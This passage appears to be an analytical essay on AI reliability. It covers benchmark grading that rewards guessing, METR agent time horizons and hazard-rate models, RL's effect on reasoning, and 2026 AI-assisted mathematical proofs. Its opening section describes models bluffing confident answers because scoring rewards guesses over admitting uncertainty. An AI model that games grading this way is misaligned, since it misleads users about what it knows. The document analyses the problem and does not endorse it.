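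Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining bluffs on grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of getting a birthday right, guessing earns it a tenth of a point on average and never lowers its score. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

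They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,$$

which simplifies to $p>t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. Someone who is 80% sure then loses one point on average by answering, while someone who is 95% sure gains half a point.

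Grading may lead developers who want a high place on a leaderboard to tolerate bluffing, and training can create the same incentive. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually scores each attempt as a pass or a failure, so a lucky guess earns more than declining to answer unless developers penalize wrong answers. Changing this requires different rewards but no new architecture. The model must also be able to estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right, because a penalty won't stop it from giving a wrong answer it is certain about.

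### The half-life of an agent

Short questions can't show how errors build up over a day's work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures this on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It times skilled people on most of the tasks and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve to estimate the agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the agent has an even chance of completing it. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

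Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts the horizon at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5=0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noisy data.

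This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. But the fit doesn't support the conclusion that language models are doomed, because the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months, which means that the failure rate per minute was halving over the same period. The success rate can therefore still decline exponentially with task length while agents complete longer and longer tasks. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

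Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve is

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if $k=1$ and declines during a task if $k<1$. As Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, $k$ was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

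In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. According to Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon*, its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, a level superforecasters had expected only by the end of the year. The table shows each curve's prediction, assuming a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours.

| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
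|---|---:|---:|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 14 min |
| Weibull curve with $k=0.6$ | 2 h 25 min | under 1 min |
| Reported for Mythos Preview | 3 h 6 min | – |

The reported figure is less than 0.2 of the 50% horizon, so assuming a constant error rate overstates the model's reliability on tasks of a few hours. The figure supports little more than that, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The true ratio could be considerably lower.

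Much useful work needs the reliability in the last column, where the evidence is weakest. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and that we can't tell from the data which is right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

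Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. This result supports LeCun's emphasis on physical tasks better than his argument about tokens does.

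### Do agents recover from their mistakes?

A declining failure rate could mean that agents recover from errors, but a mixture of tasks can produce the same decline. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on some tasks and 100 hours on others. Among tasks that take a day, nearly all its successes will be on those with the 100-hour half-life, so the overall failure rate falls over time even though the rate within each task is constant.

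METR's data suggest that tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every run of every task, it would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64. Most of its failures therefore seem to come from tasks it can't do rather than from bad luck along the way.

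*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing a similar two-hour task once. Two runs of a one-hour task should then both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, however much the tasks differ from each other. For five leading models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5, two runs of a one-hour task both succeeded more often than one run of a two-hour task. Taken literally, this means the failure rate rises as a task goes on.

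Zhao is cautious about this conclusion, which assumes, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent and that difficult tasks are equally common at every length. The conclusion no longer holds in METR's newer data when the analysis includes only tasks with times measured from people's attempts. Another possible explanation is that longer tasks are harder for an AI per minute of human time. To distinguish this from compounding errors, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths and insert mistakes to see whether the agent recovers. Until they do, the shape of METR's curve is poor evidence for either side.

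### Errors that any learner would make

Imitating human text leads models to repeat the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA measures, to continue a mistake as someone who makes mistakes would, and to invent a birthday because people who write about birthdays usually give one. Post-training can reduce all three errors. Teaching the model more facts is a less certain remedy. One study that Kalai and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination at first and later raised it. The remaining bluffs, where a model has good reason to doubt its answer, come at least partly from how models are graded.

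No training method would let a system know a birthday it had never encountered. A child who has watched the world for four years doesn't know it either, and neither would Sutton's agent until it met the person or read about them. A learner without that information can avoid an error by admitting ignorance, but it can give the right answer only by luck. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about decryption. If a code is too hard for any practical computer to break, greater intelligence won't recover the message.

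LeCun's other explanation for hallucination also applies more widely than he suggests. He told Fridman that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the rest is so varied that no training can cover it. In his example, replacing a few words of an English question with words from another language turned a good answer into nonsense. Any system that learns from a finite amount of data, including a robot trained on video, will meet situations unlike its training. How well it handles them depends on how well it generalises, and text may or may not be worse training data for that.

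People also fail more often as tasks get longer. In METR's early data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than models at correcting earlier mistakes. He also warned that the figures combine people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly on longer tasks even if nobody corrected a mistake. Testing the same people repeatedly on tasks of different lengths would help show which explanation is right.

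## Can a model trained on human text surpass the people who wrote it?

A model that caught every slip in its own reasoning could still be limited to what its sources knew. Yudkowsky argued that the pretraining loss sets no such limit, but his argument doesn't show that any trained model exceeds its sources' knowledge. A model might do so in three ways: the mistakes of different writers may cancel out, the model may combine knowledge spread across different writers, or later training may reward it for results that nobody has written down.

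### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose 60% of writers answer some question correctly and the other 40% are spread evenly over eight wrong answers. A model that matches this corpus gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, so at a temperature of 1 it is as reliable as the average writer. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 95% of the time, and near zero it is almost always right. Lowering the temperature helps even if most writers are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. But if 60% of writers share one mistake, the model will almost always repeat it at a temperature near zero.

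Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained three language models, each with 50 million weights, on games people played on the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the written moves character by character and were never given a board or the rules. The first trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating.

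At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they lacked this advantage. The third model did not surpass the people in its training data.

The accompanying theorem explains why temperature matters. Let $f_1,\dots,f_k$ be the players, each equally likely to have supplied any given move, and let $R(f)$ be the average quality of the moves that $f$ makes. A model that fits the games perfectly plays like the average of the players, $\bar f$, so

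$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R(f_i)\ \le\ \max_i R(f_i).$$

At a temperature of 1, then, the model can't beat the best player in its training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can beat that player at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always playing the most probable move would. The proof assumes unlimited data and players who all face the same positions, and neither assumption holds for real games.

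The lower temperature helped mainly in a few positions. It raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This makes sense if a weak player often plays reasonably until making one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is usually still decent.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player isn't just a careless 2000-rated one. Averaging can remove the slips but can't supply an idea that hardly any of the players had. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

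The same limit applies to text. A low temperature should help with a question that people get wrong in many different ways, but it should hurt when the popular answer is a superstition, as with the TruthfulQA question about breaking a mirror.

### Joining up what different people know

Zhang and colleagues also consider specialists. If two writers each know a different half of a subject perfectly and guess among ten possible answers on the other half, each is right 55% of the time. In their combined writing, the right answer to any question has a probability of 0.55 and each wrong answer has a probability of 0.05, so a model trained on that writing is always right at low temperature.

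Because writers specialize, a language model can more easily surpass each of them in breadth. Cardiologists mostly write about hearts and botanists about plants, and few people dispute that a model trained on both has a wider range than either. It is harder to show that a model can combine their knowledge to find something none of them knew.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, had marked them as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Finding work that a specialist had missed was useful, but the model had discovered no new mathematics.

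A much stronger case is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge and Claude began working on it in earnest on 6 October. They made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several existing methods, and Alpöge credits Claude with key ideas for the combination.

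Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people, if any, know all of that in depth. The proof used knowledge that Alpöge, its human author, lacked. He chose the approach, but he conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

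This may not be a clear case of recombination by a language model. The account of who contributed what comes mainly from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He also steered the work, so he and the model share credit for the combination. And nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say how much of it rearranges existing mathematics and how much is new.

An OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis, but the proof relied heavily on earlier work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If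 so, the model mainly supplied the labour that a very complicated programme required. Witten guesses that a solution to the other half of the problem is "pretty far off", because there is no similar groundwork for it.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks less like a continuation of anyone's research programme. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving it for years, read the paper the night it appeared, and her husband published her reaction in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the writing terrible and many of the citations irrelevant, and said that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the constructions others in the field had used. A first reading can't rule out that the code is made of familiar parts, but it is the sort of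 result one would expect if a model could do more than combine existing methods.

### Better odds or new abilities?

AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go players through reinforcement learning, without training on any human games. Researchers disagree more about whether reinforcement learning takes a language model beyond what it learned from text.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, provided the best-known evidence. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to its base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from about 16% to 71%. The model also began to write longer solutions and go back over earlier steps, although it was rewarded only for a correct answer in the required format.

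Three months later, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training teaches a model anything that the base model couldn't already do. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

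$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The table shows an invented test with two problems. It gives each model's chance of solving each problem in a single attempt, and its average score with 1 and with 256 attempts.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made this model twenty times better at a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. (For programming and pictures, the comparison was with models that already had some post-training.) On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved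 about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the base model managed to answer, and 24 of 25 problems had at least one valid solution. In programming, an answer has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have written them itself. This last check is much weaker evidence than the rest because it used only two competition problems.

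By contrast, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. So in these experiments, imitation added abilities, while trial and error mostly made existing ones more reliable, which is the opposite of what Sutton would lead us to expect. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned by reinforcement, so imitation only passed on what R1 could already do.

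Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result. Nvidia researchers examined that question in a 2025 paper, ProRL. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises their position as a claim that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. The 2026 paper itself argues that any gain when a model gets one attempt at a problem comes with a loss when it gets many.

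Later work suggests that total scores don't show which problems a model gains and loses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others that the base model could solve, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. (The model may still be able to solve such a problem, since with a 1% chance per attempt it would fail all eight 92% of the time.) Updates on problems that the model already solved easily could do the most harm.

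This finding undermines the simplest reading of Yue and colleagues' result, since the total can fall even when a model has learned something new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes preserving a base model's ability to solve problems that it gets right only occasionally. It says that extending a model's reach requires something more, such as a stronger teacher, a carefully ordered set of tasks, search or tools.

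Better odds can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. The chances of getting each step right multiply together, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a multiplicative barrier. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so even pass@256 would almost certainly be zero. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model completes the proof 12% of the time. Training has taught it no new kind of step, but it now produces proofs that the base model would almost never have completed.

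This seems to me the most useful way to reconcile the findings, although it doesn't fit every case.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed which final answers a model gave, but not how the network internally represented its errors in arithmetic. This supports the view that training mostly improves the odds of a correct answer.

### Results that nobody had written down

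Most tests can't show that a model surpasses people, because somebody already knows the answers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI. The score shows that Astra can match the specialists who set the problems. Open problems are a better and harder test of whether a model can go further. In a fixed-budget run by Epoch, AI solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems.

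One of the clearest successes came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with about $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for a fixed $\delta > 0$. A mathematician later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper. So people checked and explained this result, which is still unusual.

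In September, OpenAI released a 166-page proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but said they had learned very little from it. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses. In October, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean version and the written paper don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so the model may have produced two different proofs.

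The largest release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Many, but not all, of the proofs have Lean versions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Independent mathematicians had barely begun to examine the rest. The release is strong evidence that the model can solve open problems, but the 372 groups cannot yet all be counted as confirmed discoveries.

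The Riemann proof has had the most thorough formal check. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had used several independent checking programs to certify that both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis were correct. In early December, the institute offering a million-dollar prize for the problem had not decided whether to award it, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no human fully understood the proof.

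### What the checker contributes

These results refute the claim that a system which starts from human text can never go beyond what people have worked out. They don't show that imitating text is enough, because the systems were also trained on rewards, and some had tools, long searches or an expert to guide them. Nor do they show how much each of these contributed. The models presumably learned Balaban's techniques and fifty years of number theory from text, while training on rewards taught them to use such knowledge to get a correct answer.

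Nor do the results contradict LeCun or Sutton as directly as they may seem to, since both exempted mathematics from their criticism.

A reliable checker helps both in training, where it supplies the reward, and in use, where it picks out the correct attempts. Suppose one attempt in a thousand produces a valid proof. With 5,000 attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of finding one is over 99%. Without a checker, someone would have to find about five valid proofs among 4,995 invalid ones. Something similar happened in the first round of First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics earlier in 2026. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved perhaps eight problems and also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

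Checking also affects which successes people can recognise. A model might give better advice on a labour dispute than any negotiator, but nobody could establish that by reading the advice, or run the same dispute 5,000 times to test it. Superhuman results may therefore be concentrated in mathematics partly because people can confirm them there, but this is not evidence that models surpass people elsewhere.

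*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) gives the most forceful sceptical reading of the result. Marcus calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that Claude could not have achieved it without a brilliant mathematician to guide it, a symbolic checker, and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. No comparable library or checker exists for medicine or business. He adds that the proof has not yet produced a new technique or general lesson, and compares it to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but had little effect on anything else.

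The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of this argument, because Deep Blue was built for chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about history. The point about human guidance is strong for the Riemann proof but may not hold for OpenAI's October results, since OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI has not published the prompts either.

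Marcus's case is stronger on how far the ability extends. A model trained against a proof checker like Lean may have learned habits that work only where such a checker exists. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.
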